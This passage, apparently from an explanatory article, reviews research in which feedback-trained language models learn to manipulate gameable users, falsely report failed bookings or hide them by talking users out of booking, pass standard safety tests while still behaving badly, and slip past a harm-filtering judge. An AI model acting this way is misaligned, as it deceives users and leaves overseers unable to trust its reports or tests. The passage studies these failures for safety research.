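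A real model still needs enough examples to learn from. In a post with the same title as the paper, the team argues that the number of examples matters more than their share, since a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies ordinary users who deliberately use feedback to change a model for everyone. It likewise raises the possibility that such manipulation doesn't get harder as models and datasets grow. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and users rate 1 per cent of them, a 2 per cent minority would supply 20,000 ratings a day.

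The model also has to recognize which users are gameable. With the invented rewards, manipulating a user raises the expected reward only if the user has a more than 37.5 per cent chance (0.3/0.8) of being gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue must be about 29 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level.

Williams and colleagues tested weaker clues, but in populations where half the users were gameable. The model easily learned to use an arbitrary trait, manipulating users who liked red but not those who liked blue. It had more trouble when users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. In those cases, about 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users. If only 2 per cent of users were gameable, a clue 3.75 times as common among them would raise the probability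 that a user was gameable to only about 7 per cent. The evidence that a model can target a tiny minority is therefore strong when it has revealing notes about its users, but weaker when it has to guess from a message or two.

Paid raters are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were a partial exception, since they wrote the conversations they rated and could reveal something about themselves.

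### Why the standard tests missed it

The team ran three public tests on the trained models. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user says she likes it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three:

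| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, all gameable, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

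The model that lied about bookings had the same scores as the original because none of the tests includes a failed booking for it to lie about. The model that targeted 2 per cent of therapy users scored slightly better than the original because the test prompts don't contain the notes that trigger its bad behavior. Only the models for politics and for fully gameable therapy users scored noticeably worse, and not on every test.

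A reader of the team's post asked whether the tests would work if they included those notes. The team expected much worse scores in that case. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on every user's stored memory, and would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behavior. A company would need to run the tests itself, since outside testers don't have its users' data.

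### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behavior by adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons and a similar public dataset, and split each pair into a good and a bad example. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they reduced the behavior only slightly in some settings.

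It did improve the test scores (last row of the table). The safety data resembles the public tests more than it resembles a conversation with a gameable user, so the model could learn to behave well on the tests while still behaving badly with such users. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Removing conversations that a judge flags

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations that users had liked and remove the harmful ones before training. GPT-4o-mini judged harm using a short general instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale. Another version used the flagged conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case, and the benefits of the scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

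Using a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data failed in therapy talk and politics. The judge caught most of them, but the model still became harmful. Suppose the judge keeps replies with a harm score of up to 2, and gameable users prefer replies that score 2 to those that score 1. Training on the remaining replies pushes the model toward more harmful ones, and nothing in the data keeps it from going past 2. In therapy talk, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation. A stricter limit would have been hard to use, because the original model's therapy replies already scored about 2.

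Cursor dealt with broken tool calls by keeping them as bad examples. Doing the same with the flagged conversations was less effective, partly because a judge can't penalize what it doesn't detect.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge did miss much of the harm. Filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. When one user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested that she try a shorter film first. It never mentioned that the ticket system had failed. Each sentence sounds like reasonable advice, and the user may never discover that she was misled, whereas she would eventually find out about a false booking.

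This happened even though the judge could see the error and the team had told it that hiding errors from the user was a form of deception. Access to the log is not enough if the judge has to make a general decision about harm. It might have worked better to ask the judge a narrower question, whether the next reply after a failed tool call mentions the failure. This check would catch the lie, the discouragement and the request for more details. But it would have to be part of the reward for every failed call, and a company can only write such a rule for failures it has thought of.

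In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares repeated filtering to whack-a-mole. Removing one form of manipulation leaves an incentive to find another as long as users reward the result. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by today's standards, and a better one would probably have detected the discouragement. But the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that policies trained against much stronger judges have also learned to mislead them.

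The judge was more useful for blocking replies in finished conversations than for cleaning the training data. In therapy and political conversations, it could have stopped most harmful replies before users saw them. If it blocked nearly all replies to a user, a different model would still need to answer her.

An audience member at Carroll's talk suggested finding gameable users and leaving their ratings out of training. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the trained model could sometimes name the traits it was responding to. Leaving out those ratings would remove the incentive to target these users, but it wouldn't help with bookings, where every user can be deceived.

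### What the model wrote when asked to reason first

The team also asked some trained models to write out their reasoning where the user couldn't see it. Training had changed this reasoning, even though the models never wrote any during training. The therapy model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even when the notes ruled out any benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

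In a booking conversation, the trained model's reasoning included a plan to be helpful "without mentioning the error". When given room to reason, the model stopped inventing bookings but still hid the failure. A monitor could easily spot that plan, but would find the therapy model's reasoning harder to judge because much of it described concern for the user. These are selected examples, produced with a prompt that pushed the model hard to explain its motives. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

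### From simulated users to real ones

The most serious objection is that the team built the result into the simulation. They told the rater that gameable users wanted approval for harmful habits, so a policy that maximised the ratings was bound to approve of them. This is a fair criticism of the ratings, but the instructions didn't determine how quickly safety training would fail, whether the model would distinguish between two kinds of user, or what it would do when a judge blocked its first strategy.

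Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real ones. Some people like validation, some rate advice before its consequences appear, and some may reward harmful replies on purpose. Users' ratings of potentially harmful Claude conversations support the first two points. But the simulated minority rewarded validation every time. Real people would sometimes ignore the rating button or dislike the advice, so the model would need more data to learn the pattern.

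The booking result depends least on assumptions about the users' character. Anyone who can't see a tool call can believe a false report about it, and most people would rather hear that they have a table. The setup is unrealistic in that the booking system always fails. The team also concedes that risky actions always turned out well in the advice setting, which they don't in real life. They aimed to show that such behavior *can* emerge, and the experiments don't measure how often it does in real products.

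The 8-billion-parameter model in these experiments dates from 2024 and may be easier to corrupt than a current one. Harmful behavior also increased when the team repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. An alternative to KTO that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model or algorithm, but 27 billion parameters is still small. Stronger models may have more robust safety training, but they may also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear. The team expects better training methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. When they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly.

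Williams and colleagues didn't use real people because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They point to Wen and colleagues, whose human raters became easier to mislead as training went on. They call that a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, since a model knows less about a paid rater than about a user. This doesn't hold for every task, because a user may know her own situation far better than a rater does and may find out within minutes that the advice was wrong.

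In a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) report misalignment in models that compete for audiences, which extends the concern from winning one user's approval to winning many people's attention. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for manipulation over several turns. It measures how finished models behave, not how training on feedback changes them. GPT-4o plays both the user and the judge, so the doubts about simulated people apply here too.

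More realistic simulators would help. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that training a simulator to match the content of real users' messages doesn't necessarily make it harder to tell from a person, and proposes rewarding it for being hard to tell from one. To repeat the therapy experiment convincingly, a simulator would also have to press thumbs-up and thumbs-down when real users would.

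*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real people rather than simulated users, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and decisions changed, in some cases with real stakes. This distinction matters here because training on approval can reinforce a tactic only if it works on the people giving the approval. The study doesn't test training on feedback, so it doesn't show whether people would reward a model for manipulating them.

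A company could test the booking result without deceiving anyone on purpose. Its logs already record which tool calls failed and what the assistant told the customer next. If the company counted false reports of success before and after each round of training on user ratings, it would know whether its model was learning to lie about failures. It could run this check before releasing a new version by replaying old failures to it.
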